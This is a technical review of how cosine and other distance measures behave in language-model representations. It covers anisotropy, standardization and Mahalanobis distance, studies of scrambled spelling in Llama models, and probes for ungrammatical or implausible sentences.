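If unrelated tokens had no direction in common, their average cosine similarity would be about 0. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured this average in BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and XLNet using 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. They also calculated how much each of the 768 dimensions contributes to it, which is possible because the dot product in the cosine formula is a sum with one term per dimension.

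If anisotropy came from the whole space, each dimension would contribute about 0.1%. In fact, one dimension often contributed most of it.

| Model and layer | Anisotropy | Share from the largest dimension | r² after removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 0.05 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 0.82 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 0.57 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97% | 0.03 |

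The last column shows how well the cosines from the other 767 dimensions predict the full cosines. In layer 11 of BERT, they explain only 5% of the variation. Removing one dimension therefore almost completely changes which tokens count as similar. In GPT-2, the figure falls to 23% only after three dimensions are removed.

When two vectors share one large value, cosine distance can hide a change in their other values. For example, the vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a dot product of 10,000, and each has a squared length of 10,001, so their cosine distance is 1 − 10,000/10,001, or about 0.0001. Without the first dimension, they are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their cosine distance is 1.

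Their Euclidean distance is √2 with or without the first dimension, because subtraction cancels a value that both vectors share. A dimension that varies a lot can still dominate Euclidean distance. After removing the dimension with the highest variance, Timkey and van Schijndel could still explain 99% of the variation in BERT's Euclidean distances at layer 12, but only 43% at layer 11 and 3% in XLNet's last layer.

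The dominant dimensions would be less of a concern if the models depended on them as much as the cosine does. To test this, Timkey and van Schijndel set one dimension at a time to zero and measured how much the model's word predictions changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dimensions that dominate the cosine hardly affected the predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT's last layer.

Several dominant dimensions respond strongly to full stops or to the first position in the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, first-position tokens had an average cosine similarity above 0.99 to one another, compared with 0.62 for other tokens. Moving a word to the start of the text could therefore produce a large distance unrelated to the word's meaning. Mohebbi and colleagues avoided this by leaving the beginning of each sentence and the punctuation in place.

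### Three remedies

Timkey and van Schijndel tested three ways to reduce the influence of these dimensions:

- Standardization, which Alleman and colleagues also used, centers every dimension and puts them all on the same scale.
- All-but-the-top subtracts the mean vector and removes the few directions in which the vectors vary most.
- Ranking replaces the values in each vector with their ranks, so that an extreme value counts only as the highest or lowest.

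They judged these methods by how well the resulting similarities matched people's ratings of 4,577 word pairs. Standardization worked best overall, though it did not help in BERT's early layers. Ranking helped in every layer of every model, but often by less. With the original vectors, the last layers seemed to match the ratings less well. After standardization, they matched as well as the middle layers or better, so they had not lost the information.

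So a distance curve can fall near the top of a network because one dimension grew. Standardization protects Alleman and colleagues' results from this problem, but Mohebbi and colleagues used raw cosine distance.

He and colleagues also tried standardization. For the compounds in natural English sentences, the similarities of true synonyms before and after standardization had a rank correlation of 0.97 in BERT and 0.94 in LLaMA2, so the ranking of compounds by how well their synonyms fit is fairly robust. The check covers only true synonyms, so it does not show whether standardization would increase the difference in similarity between true synonyms and random words.

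Another option is Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between two vectors in each dimension. Suppose two vectors differ by 10 in one dimension and by 1 in each of 100 others. The large difference makes up half of the squared Euclidean distance, but only about 9% of the Manhattan distance. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) chose Manhattan distance for this reason in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, where they measured how much each token contributes to another.

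### When the scale of a dimension is arbitrary

Even without an extreme dimension, the cosine depends on the scale of each dimension, which training does not always determine. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved this for a simple kind of recommender system. The system learns a vector for each user and each item, and uses their dot product to predict whether the user will like the item.

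Suppose a user has the vector (2, 3) and two films have (1, 1) and (1, −1). The predicted scores are 5 and −1, and the films' cosine similarity is 0. If we divide the first number of every user by 10 and multiply the first number of every film by 10, the user becomes (0.2, 3) and the films become (10, 1) and (10, −1). The scores are still 5 and −1, but the films' cosine similarity is now 99/101, or about 0.98, so we can't determine from the predictions which cosine is right.

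Whether training allows this depends on regularization, a penalty that keeps the learned numbers small. In the models that Steck and colleagues studied, X is a table of which users chose which items. Two learned matrices, A and B, approximate it as XABᵀ. The rows of XA are the user vectors and the rows of B are the item vectors. One common training objective is to minimize

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

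Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Both terms depend only on the product ABᵀ. A diagonal matrix D can rescale the dimensions of A while its inverse rescales those of B, and the product stays the same:

(AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = ADD⁻¹Bᵀ = ABᵀ

Every choice of D gives an equally good solution, but the cosines differ. If the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one choice gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly 0.

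The other objective penalizes the user and item vectors separately:

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

This fixes the scale of each dimension, so the solution is unique apart from rotations, which do not affect cosines. Uniqueness does not guarantee that the cosines measure similarity well, and Steck and colleagues leave open whether they do.

Steck and colleagues prove this only for these linear models, though they expect similar or larger problems in deep networks. The argument applies directly to BERT's last layer, layer 12, because its vectors go only to the parts of the network that make the predictions. One could use the final normalization step to multiply one dimension of these vectors by 10, then divide the weights applied to that dimension by 10. BERT's predictions would stay the same, but the cosines between its layer 12 vectors would change.

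In the lower layers, rescaling one dimension would usually change what the model computes, because each layer adds its output to the running vector and then normalizes the result using all the dimensions together. The proof therefore doesn't show that BERT's cosines are arbitrary at every layer, only that good predictions alone don't guarantee that cosine measures similarity of meaning.

### When cosine is reliable

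Cosine works well when no dimension dominates. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 similarity measures on sentence vectors from 19 models, using seven datasets of human-labeled sentence pairs. In ten models whose variance was well spread across dimensions, the best alternative improved on cosine by only 0.001 in rank correlation with the labels. In the other nine, which included BERT and GPT-2, the average improvement was 0.055. The measures that did better were mainly based on ranks or absolute differences.

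The improvement was greater for models with a larger share of their total variance in their largest dimension (rank correlation 0.86). In GPT-2, this share was 41%, and two random sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.996. Model size and vector length did not explain the pattern.

To test the cause, Parupudi removed the ten directions with the most variance from each model. In the nine models with concentrated variance, cosine's average correlation with the labels rose from 0.32 to 0.42, and the alternatives' advantage over cosine shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10%. In the other ten models, removing the top directions made cosine slightly worse, because those directions contained useful information. A researcher should therefore check whether a model's variance is concentrated before removing its top directions.

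Parupudi's experiment compares different sentences, whereas a paired distance compares two versions of the same token. A dominant dimension may hardly change between the two versions, so the best measure for sentence pairs may not be the best for paired distances. The variance check is still a useful warning.

A strongly anisotropic model can still perform well. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports that the two model families with the strongest transfer, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, were also the most anisotropic, with an average random cosine of 0.99 at the layer examined. The anisotropy harmed certain measurements of the models but not the transfer itself.

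### Distances in units of normal variation

A movement of 2 is unremarkable in a dimension that normally varies by 4, but a movement of 0.3 is large in one that normally varies by 0.1. Diagonal Mahalanobis distance takes this into account. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, use it to detect unusual changes between neighboring layers. For a difference vector δ, the formula is

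d = ‖(δ − μ) / σ‖

Here μ and σ contain each dimension's mean and standard deviation in ordinary cases, and the formula divides each dimension by its own standard deviation. The two movements above form the difference vector (2, 0.3). If the means are zero and the standard deviations are 4 and 0.1, the rescaled vector is (0.5, 3), with a length of about 3.04. The first dimension accounts for 98% of the squared length before rescaling, and the second accounts for 97% afterward.

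This also solves the problem in the film example. If someone multiplies a dimension by 10, its differences and its standard deviation both become ten times as large, so their ratio stays the same.

When standardizing paired distances, it matters which ordinary cases supply the standard deviations. They could come from token vectors in normal text, as in Alleman and colleagues' standardization, or from the difference vectors of harmless changes, such as swaps that leave a sentence acceptable. With the second choice, a large distance would mean that the word moved in a way that harmless changes seldom produce, which is closer to what a study of anomalies needs.

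Dividing by a very small standard deviation can also amplify noise, although the model may still use a low-variance feature. The diagonal version treats the dimensions as independent, so it counts the same change twice if two dimensions always move together. The full Mahalanobis distance corrects for these correlations, but with 768 dimensions it requires estimating 295,296 variances and covariances instead of 768 standard deviations.

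### Comparing distances between layers

BERT's anisotropy varies by layer, so the same paired distance can mean different things at different layers. The table uses Timkey and van Schijndel's measurements for the 12-layer BERT. The distance between random tokens is one minus the anisotropy.

| Layer | Anisotropy | Distance between random tokens | A paired distance of 0.10 as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
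| 1 | 0.154 | 0.846 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.234 | 0.766 | 13% |
| 6 | 0.382 | 0.618 | 16% |
| 9 | 0.380 | 0.620 | 16% |
| 11 | 0.506 | 0.494 | 20% |
| 12 | 0.370 | 0.630 | 16% |

Suppose a swap always moves a word by 20% of the distance between random tokens. The raw distance would fall from 0.17 at layer 1 to 0.10 at layer 11, then rise to 0.13 at layer 12, even though the relative movement stayed the same. Anisotropy alone is therefore unlikely to have produced the overall rise that Mohebbi and colleagues found, because it compresses distances in most of the higher layers. But it could easily produce a change between the last two layers.

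Newer models may need a larger correction. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports average similarities above 0.90 between unrelated questions in several Qwen models. At an average similarity of 0.90, the average distance between unrelated questions is 0.10, so a distance of 0.05 is half as large as the distance between unrelated questions. The paper corrects for this by dividing by one minus the random similarity, as Scaled Similarity does.

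Dividing by the random distance works well if the dominant dimension has the same large value for every token. In the example with (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1), unrelated tokens would also be about 0.0001 apart, so the ratio would correctly be about 1. But if the first value is 100 for half of all tokens and 0 for the rest, and the other dimensions are still unrelated, the average random distance is about 0.75, because only a quarter of the pairs have 100 in both vectors. If both versions of a word have 100, the ratio is then about 0.0001, even though the rest of the vector has changed completely. Such a dimension needs to be standardized before any division.

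*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses a second measure of anisotropy that can help with this choice. It divides the length of the average vector by the average length of the vectors. A ratio near 1 means the vectors share a large common part, which subtracting the mean would remove. The ratio is also close to 1 in the example where half the tokens have the value 100, so a researcher should also check the variance of each dimension.

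Correcting the distances can also create a misleading resemblance to probing accuracy. Across BERT's 12 layers, anisotropy correlates at 0.79 with the accuracy of Mohebbi and colleagues' word-swap probe. If the raw paired distance were the same at every layer, dividing it by the random distance would still produce a curve that correlates at 0.68 with accuracy. That correlation would come entirely from the random distance, which contains no information about swaps.

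Comparing two perturbations at the same layer avoids this problem. If ungrammatical swaps move words twice as far as acceptable ones at layer 8, dividing both distances by the same baseline leaves the ratio at 2. A dominant dimension could still distort both distances, so the researcher would have to check that the ratio stays similar after standardization.

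## Scrambled spelling in Llama models

Scrambling a word's letters usually gives the model different tokens, so the word's representation starts far from the original and then moves closer to it. In *Word Form Matters*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured this in Llama, Meta's family of left-to-right models, and interpreted the falling distance as recovery of the word's meaning. Some recovery probably happens, since other researchers have decoded the intended word from misspelled input. But two vectors can also converge for other reasons, and the study's check against the models' behavior is weaker than it looks.

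The direction of a distance curve depends partly on where it starts. A swapped word in BERT keeps its token embedding, so its two vectors begin close together and have more room to move apart than to converge. Scrambling a word changes its tokens, so its two vectors begin far apart and have more room to converge. This pattern isn't specific to misspelling. When *TokDrift* (2025) changed names and spacing in program code, similarity to the original also started near 0 and increased with depth.

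### Scrambling and masking

The sentences come from SQuAD, a collection of Wikipedia passages with questions. Wang and colleagues kept 7,556 of 20,000 samples. The target word had to have at least ten letters and be a single token when spelled correctly. Few rare words meet both conditions, so the results mainly concern long words that are fairly common.

The first and last letters always stay in place. The scramble ratio is the share of the other letters that the researchers shuffled:

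scramble ratio = scrambled letters / letters that may move

The researchers used scrambling ratios of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Ten of the 12 letters in "relationship" may move, so at a ratio of 0.5 they shuffled five neighboring letters, turning "onshi" into "niosh" and the whole word into "relatinioshp". At 0.25, two or three letters would move.

They also varied how much of the surrounding text remained, again in five steps from all of it to none, by replacing words with underscores. They ran the resulting 25 combinations through Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters. The published version adds an 8-billion-parameter Llama and two Qwen models, with similar results.

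### Comparing one token with several

The intact word is one token, but the scrambled word is usually several. For example, the tokenizer might split "relatinioshp" into "rel", "atin", "ios" and "hp". Llama processes text from left to right, so the vector for "rel" cannot reflect the letters after it, and the model has processed the whole word only when it reaches "hp". Wang and colleagues therefore defined their score at each layer as the cosine similarity between the last piece's vector and the intact word's vector. This score equals one minus the paired distance. At the input, "hp" has the same embedding as in any other text, so there is no reason to expect it to resemble "relationship".

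The score mixes the effects of misspelling a word and splitting it. Splitting can distort the model's predictions even when every letter is correct. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) forced Llama-2-7B to process familiar words in two pieces. When they split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicted nearly the same next words as for the intact token. When they split it into "advance" and "d", its predictions included "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" began "draft" or "diet". A scrambled word may therefore get a low score because its last piece happens to look like the start of another word.

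### Results by layer

Intact words scored about 1 throughout, as expected. Scrambled words started near 0, even when few letters had moved, and their scores rose with depth. Among these, lightly scrambled words ended with the highest scores, while fully scrambled words reached only about 0.5 in the final layer.

Wang and colleagues describe reconstruction under light scrambling as near-perfect, but they also write that full scrambling lags by 30%. If they mean 30 percentage points, the score for light scrambling is about 0.8. If they mean 30% in relative terms, it is about 0.71. Even a cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees, so the two vectors are still clearly different.

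In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores of heavily scrambled words declined again in the later layers. The team suggests that larger models reinterpret such words as unrelated to the originals. But the last layers of a left-to-right model mainly work toward predicting the next word, so the decline may only mean that the scrambled and original words lead to different predictions. A useful test would be whether correctly spelled words split into pieces show the same decline.

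Removing context made little difference. The curves for different amounts of context almost overlapped, even for fully scrambled words. The scores dropped only when no context remained, and then only slightly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models rely on the form of the word, whereas people turn to context when the form is not enough.

Part of this result follows from the design. In a left-to-right model, words after the target cannot affect its vector, so masking them does not change it. Masking earlier words can change the vectors of both the intact and the scrambled word. If both versions appear in the same masked sentence, their similarity may stay the same even though context affects both.

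A scrambled long word also usually has only one solution, which leaves little for context to resolve. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (Sperduti, 2025) proposes that models cope with scrambling partly because relatively few English words become indistinguishable when the order of their inner letters is ignored, as "form" and "from" do. A stricter test would use a string with two solutions, such as "csaual", which could be "casual" or "causal". The earlier words favor "casual" in "The clothes he wore were csaual" and "causal" in "The link they found was csaual". If a model uses context, the vector of the last piece of "csaual" should be closer to "casual" in the first sentence and to "causal" in the second.

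### How the pieces come together

Wang and colleagues also added up the attention that the last piece gives to all the pieces of its word, including itself. The total increased with scrambling at every layer, and certain heads consistently contributed a large share. The team concluded that these heads specialize in word form.

The total, however, is biased toward words split into more tokens. An intact word is a single token, so only its attention to itself counts, while a word split into four tokens adds the attention weights of all four to the sum. If heavier scrambling splits words into more tokens, the total can grow without any specialized response to misspelling.

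Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, used a control that removes this bias. For example, they compared the typo "youneg", which has the tokens "you" and "neg", with the correct word "young" split into "y" and "oung". They looked for neurons in the feed-forward networks that were more active for the typo than for either the intact or the split word. In Llama 3 models, many of these neurons were in the last fifth of the layers.

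In an appendix to the published version, Wang and colleagues calculated their score at several points inside each layer of the smallest model. Attention raised the score, while the raw output of the feed-forward network often scored slightly lower. They inferred that a feed-forward network cannot combine the pieces of a word, because it processes each token separately.

Busigin and Pinter's interventions contradict this inference, at least for Llama-2-7B. They paired words whose splits began with the same piece, such as "folder" and "food", which both began with "fo". The model reconstructed one word in each pair well ("folder") and the other poorly ("food"). Across 6,254 pairs, they copied the output of an early feed-forward network from the successful word's run into the failed one's. This closed 53% of the gap between the two runs in similarity to the successful word. Copying the attention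 output closed only 1%, because attention supplied nearly the same information from the shared first piece in both runs. In this model, attention brings in information from the earlier piece, and the feed-forward network combines it with the last piece.

The score can miss this. Suppose that before the feed-forward network, the intact word has the vector (3, 0) and the scrambled word has (3, 2), which gives a cosine of 0.83. The network adds (1, 0) to the first and (1, −2) to the second. These outputs have a cosine of only 0.45, but both sums are (4, 0), so the two words now have identical vectors. The outputs have to differ because the second also removes the difference caused by scrambling.

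### The check against behavior

If the score measures recovered meaning, a scrambled word with a high score should lead to much the same predictions as the intact word. Wang and colleagues tested this with KL divergence, also called relative entropy, which Alleman and colleagues applied to attention weights. Here it measures how much the next-word probabilities after the altered text differ from those after the original. For example, if the probability of "with" falls from 80% to 50% and that of "between" rises from 20% to 50%, the divergence is about 0.19.

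For each word, the researchers took pairs of scramble ratios i and j that were a fixed step apart. They multiplied the difference in final-layer score by the difference in divergence from the original:

C = (scoreᵢ − scoreⱼ) × (KLᵢ − KLⱼ)

The product is negative when the version with the lower score has the larger divergence. As the step between the two ratios increased to 1, the share of negative products approached 100% in all three models. The team took this as evidence that the score reflects semantic reconstruction.

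However, a step of 1 leaves only one pair, the fully scrambled word and the intact word. The intact word is compared with itself, so its score is 1 and its divergence is 0. A scrambled word will nearly always have a lower score and a larger divergence, which makes the product negative, so almost any measure of similarity would pass this test.

The intact word also appears in one pair at every smaller step. The table shows the share of products that would be negative if score and divergence were unrelated among the scrambled versions, in which case half of the remaining products would be negative by chance.

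| Step between scramble ratios | Pairs for each word | Pairs with the intact word | Negative products expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 62.5% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 67% |
| 0.75 | 2 | 1 | 75% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The expected share rises to 100% even though the score carries no information about how the scrambled versions differ in behavior. The real shares may well be higher at the smaller steps, but showing by how much would require leaving out the intact word.

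The remaining pairs are also weak evidence because more scrambling should both lower the score and change the predictions. The score will therefore tend to fall as the predictions change more, even if words with higher scores are no better understood at a given level of scrambling. A better test would compare different words at the same scramble ratio.

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, did something similar by holding the amount of corruption fixed. They deleted words, replaced them, shuffled their inner letters or inserted irrelevant sentences, then compared the vectors of the prompt's last token with and without the corruption. In small transformers trained on number sequences, the cosine similarity between these vectors predicted well whether the model still answered correctly. Its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher similarity than a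 randomly chosen failure, was between 0.80 and 0.95. Guessing would give 0.5.

In five pretrained language models, the results depended on the task and the corruption. With shuffled letters, successes and failures often had similar cosines, and linear probes distinguished them better. These vectors come from the end of the prompt rather than the scrambled word, so the results don't refute Wang and colleagues, but they show that cosine can be much less closely related to correct answers once the amount of corruption is fixed.

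### Why the final layer is a poor place to check

Wang and colleagues used only final-layer scores in their check. The model computes its next-word probabilities directly from the final-layer vector, so if the prompt ends with the scrambled word, similar vectors should normally give similar predictions, whether or not the model has recovered the word's meaning. If the prompt continues, later tokens cannot attend to that final-layer vector, because attention in each layer uses the output of the layer below. The score is then only indirectly connected to the model's answer. In either case, the check does not show what the score means in the middle layers.

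Busigin and Pinter made this comparison at every layer. They used correctly spelled words that they had split in two, so that the amount of scrambling couldn't affect both measures. In Llama-2-7B, the rank correlation between similarity and KL divergence was strongest in the second-to-last layer, at −0.86, and much weaker in the final layer. The other 11 models showed a similar pattern.

Their results also show that a similarity score of 0.65 doesn't mean the model has recovered 65% of a word's meaning. In the fifth of splits with the highest similarity, which averaged 0.97, the model's most likely next token matched the one for the intact word 78% of the time. In the lowest fifth, similarity still averaged 0.65, but the predictions matched only 24% of the time.

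### Three reasons for a high score

A scrambled word may have a high score because the model has identified the intended word. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested this more strictly in *From Tokens to Words*. They checked whether the vector of the word's last piece was closer to the original word's input embedding than to any other in the vocabulary. In Llama-2-7B, this was true for more than 80% of correctly spelled words that they had split, and for about 40% of words with a typo. Both rates peaked around the middle of the network and then declined, but in the smaller models that Wang and colleagues tested, the score kept rising to the end. That late rise may come more from growing agreement about the next word than from recovery of the current one.

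Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, tested the same 3-billion-parameter Llama that Wang and colleagues used. They gave it correctly spelled questions split into single characters and found that it recovered about a quarter of the original tokens in early layers and most of them later. They then removed the components of the vectors that pointed toward those tokens. Accuracy dropped considerably when the removal started in an early layer, but hardly at all when it started in a late one. If scrambled words work the same way, the largest scores come after the layers where recovering the word matters most.

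The two vectors may also converge without the model recovering the original word. Both follow the same earlier text, and anisotropy makes even unrelated tokens similar in many models. In the last layers, the vectors of words that tend to have the same continuation may become more alike. For instance, "with" can follow both "rapport" and "relationship", so the model can make a similar prediction without identifying the exact word.

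Busigin and Pinter's experiment gives an idea of how high the baseline might be. When a split word failed to form properly, its last piece still had an average similarity of about 0.43 to a different intact word that shared one of its pieces. If that were also the baseline for scrambled words, He and colleagues' Scaled Similarity would turn a score of 0.5 into

(0.50 − 0.43) / (1 − 0.43) ≈ 0.12

and a score of 0.8 into 0.65. The models and layers differ, so these numbers are only an illustration. They do show why 0.5 could be almost as low as the score of the wrong word. Yet a low score need not mean that the meaning is lost, since Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, found that many models still perform notably well when nearly every word is scrambled.

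Finally, the model may still represent the word as misspelled even when the score is high. Suppose the original word's vector has length 1, and the scrambled word's vector is the same except for an added perpendicular component of length 0.2 that marks the error. The cosine between the two vectors is 1/√1.04, or about 0.98. If every misspelled word has this same extra component and correctly spelled words have none of it, a linear probe could detect the misspellings perfectly.

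Probes can detect corrupted spelling in a model's representations. Garg and Beck's probes distinguished corrupted from clean prompts almost perfectly from the earliest layers, with an AUC of 0.96 to 1.00. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained probes on three kinds of Korean typing error and tested them on a fourth, using different questions. Their average AUC ranged from 0.905 to 0.943 across four models. The typos also shifted the representations in a direction distinct from the one associated with wrong answers, whether or not the model answered correctly.

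### Controls for the scrambled words

The simplest control is to replace "relationship" in each sentence with several other words and compare each one's vector with the vector for the intact word.

| Word in the same sentence | What its similarity to "relationship" would show |
|---|---|
| "relatinioshp" | The original score |
| "relationship", split into as many pieces | The score without a misspelling |
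| "govrenmnet" | The baseline for an unrelated scrambled word |
| "friendship" | The effect of a related meaning |

If "relatinioshp" scores no higher than "govrenmnet", the rise across layers is general convergence. If it scores much higher, the vector contains something specific to "relationship", though that could still be the word's letters rather than its meaning. Comparing "relatinioshp" with "friendship", and ideally also with a real word that looks like "relationship" but means something else, would help distinguish the two. The alternatives should be about equally common, and the researcher should repeat the comparison with several unrelated words, since some will fit the sentence better than others.

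A probe for misspelling needs a similar control. If its examples of correct spelling are all single tokens, it can succeed by detecting fragments such as "hp". The correct examples should include words split into the same number of pieces as the misspelled ones, as in Tsuji and colleagues' experiment. The last pieces should also be equally common in the correct and misspelled groups. Testing should then use words and kinds of misspelling absent from the probe's training data. If the probe still works at layers where "relatinioshp" is much closer to "relationship" than the unrelated words are, the representations at those layers contain information about both the intended word and the error.

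## Implausible words and ungrammatical sentences: distance compared with probes

Unlike scrambling a word, replacing it with a different word changes which word is meant. This changes the vector from the start, even if the new word fits perfectly, so distance alone is poor evidence that the sentence has become odd. Probes are more informative because they depend on the direction of a change as well as its size. In larger models, a single direction separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences for many kinds of error, including kinds absent from the probe's training data. Researchers disagree about whether this is a general signal of ungrammaticality, and attempts to find individual components that respond only to errors have mostly failed.

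### Why a replacement needs a baseline

Changing "The baker bakes bread" to "The baker bakes sunlight" produces a paired distance at the last word partly because "sunlight" and "bread" have different embeddings. Changing "bread" to "rolls" would also produce some distance for this reason. A researcher therefore needs to know how far a plausible replacement moves the vector before attributing any of the distance to oddity.

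Periti, Cassotti and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Semantic Change through Lexical Replacements*, measured this in BERT and two multilingual models. They replaced words with synonyms, antonyms, more general terms (such as "animal" for "bird") and random words of the same part of speech. At each layer, they divided the cosine distance by the average distance for a separate set of 3,864 random replacements, so a score of 1 means the new word is as far from the original as a random word is on average.

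For nouns, adjectives and adverbs, synonyms and antonyms scored about 0.6 to 0.8 in the first layer and 0.5 to 0.6 in later ones. For verbs, the scores fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.7. Even in the later layers, then, a synonym is more than half as far away as a random word.

The distance seems to depend more on how the original word and its replacement are related than on whether the replacement makes sense in the sentence. More general nouns were consistently further from the original than antonyms were, even though "animal" is true of any bird and "cold" is absurd in "I burned my tongue because the coffee was too cold".

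Random words scored about the same at every layer, but Periti and colleagues had divided by the average distance for random words, so these scores had to stay close to 1 however much context influenced the words. They interpret the result as a sign that context has little influence on a word that doesn't belong. They report that their conclusions also held when they normalized with a made-up token, but that token is also unrelated to the sentence, so its distance may well change across layers in much the same way.

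One way to remove the effect of the words themselves is to make each word the odd one in turn. "Sunlight" is odd in "The baker bakes sunlight", and "bread" is odd in "The plant needs bread". Suppose that going from "bread" to "sunlight" always adds a vector w, and that oddity adds a vector o. The two difference vectors, odd minus normal, are then

w + o and −w + o

The difference vectors average to o because the contributions of the words cancel out, but the distances don't cancel. If w has length 10 and o is perpendicular to it with length 1, each distance is √101, or about 10.05, compared with 10 if oddity had no effect. Oddity would barely change the distance, but it would be easy to find by averaging the difference vectors. Real words don't change by exactly the same vector in every context, so the method needs many such pairs.

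### The same distance in different directions

Suppose that every normal sentence has the vector (10, 0) in a simplified two-dimensional model. The table shows four ways an anomaly could change that vector.

| Vector of the odd sentence | Cosine distance | Average difference vector | Best accuracy of a linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always (10, 0.1) | 0.00005 | (0, 0.1) | 100% |
| Always (10, 1) | 0.005 | (0, 1) | 100% |
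| (10, 1) or (10, −1), equally often | 0.005 | (0, 0) | 75% |
| (10, 5) or (10, −5), equally often | 0.106 | (0, 0) | 75% |

A linear probe divides the space with a straight line (in higher dimensions, a flat surface). When the vector always moves to (10, 1), a line halfway between the two points separates them perfectly. If it instead moves up half the time and down half the time, no line can separate both odd points from the normal point. The best line catches only the upward movements, which gives 75% accuracy if the classes are balanced. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, does no better than guessing here because the upward and downward movements cancel out. A non-linear probe could square the second number and separate the classes perfectly.

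The distance in the last row is about 2,000 times the distance in the first, but the linear probe does worse. Distance can therefore be large when a linear probe does poorly and small when it does well, and a distance curve may rise across layers while the probe's accuracy falls.

In real sentences, the second number varies even before any change is made. If its standard deviation across sentences is 0.1, a shift of 1 still stands out clearly. If the standard deviation is 1, a probe that judges one sentence at a time is right only about 69% of the time. Comparing each odd sentence with its own original would still give the right answer every time, because the odd one is always higher by exactly 1. Accuracy on pairs is therefore usually higher than accuracy on single sentences, and the two are not directly comparable.

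### Distance from ordinary text

An early study measured distance in another way that avoids comparing a word with its replacement. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, took 1,000 ordinary English sentences and fitted a normal distribution to their token vectors at each layer of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They then measured how far a new token's vector y lay from the center of this distribution:

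d = √((y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ))

This is the full Mahalanobis distance, where μ is the average vector and Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances. A token's "surprisal" is half the squared distance plus a constant, and a sentence's surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals.

They tested the method on BLiMP, a benchmark of minimal pairs, in which a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one differ as little as possible. At its best layer, RoBERTa gave the ungrammatical sentence the higher surprisal in 83.0% of pairs. When the researchers ignored the relationships between dimensions and used only the variance of each one, accuracy dropped to 75.5%.

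One way to compare kinds of anomaly is to subtract the surprisal of each normal sentence from that of its anomalous partner, then divide the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences. In RoBERTa, this gap appeared at different depths for different kinds of anomaly.

| Anomaly | Example | Layers with a clear gap |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong word form | The cats won't eating the food | From layers 3–4 |
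| Verb that doesn't suit its subject or object | The plane laughed on the runway | From about layer 9 |
| Unlikely situation | Prosecutors accuse sheriffs of committing a crime | None |

Li and colleagues warned against treating this as a clean division between grammar and meaning. One set of sentences, such as "The pilot amazed the airplane", contained errors of meaning but produced a gap in the early layers. In BERT and XLNet, only wrong word forms produced a gap.

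The models' predictions usually distinguished the sentences even where the gaps were missing. When the researchers masked the critical word, RoBERTa gave expected words like "defendants" a higher probability than words like "sheriffs" in 93.9% of cases, while surprisal identified the odd sentence in only 48.5%. For sentences like the one about the laughing plane, BERT's predictions were right in every case and its surprisal in only 52.8%. The two measures aren't perfectly comparable, since the prediction concerns one masked word and surprisal adds up all the words in an unmasked sentence. Still, a vector can lie well within the normal range even when the model's predictions strongly favor another word.

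A vector can also be unusual when nothing is wrong with the sentence. In the lower layers of all three models, rare words had much higher surprisal than common ones. This effect weakened in higher layers, but it is another reason to match replacements for frequency.

### Where models distinguish plausible from implausible sentences

Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025) looked for the first layer of Phi-2 at which implausible words can be told apart from plausible ones. Phi-2 is a left-to-right model with 2.7 billion parameters and 32 layers. The paper's title, *In Machina N400*, refers to a brain response that occurs about 400 milliseconds after a person encounters an implausible word. They built 1,520 sentences from one template and gave half of them an implausible last word, as in "The baker near the school bakes sunlight".

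A probe was trained on a single number for each sentence and layer, the average of all the rescaled activations in the sentence's token vectors. Its AUC peaked at 0.723 in layer 22 (guessing gives 0.5), and it was reliably better than guessing only in layers 18 to 30.

This result is hard to interpret because the probe's input is an average of the numbers in the representation. If an implausible word raised half the numbers and lowered the other half equally, the average would stay the same even if the changes were large. Adding the variance and other summary statistics didn't help, but these also ignore which dimensions changed. The signal may therefore exist well before layer 18 in a form the average doesn't capture.

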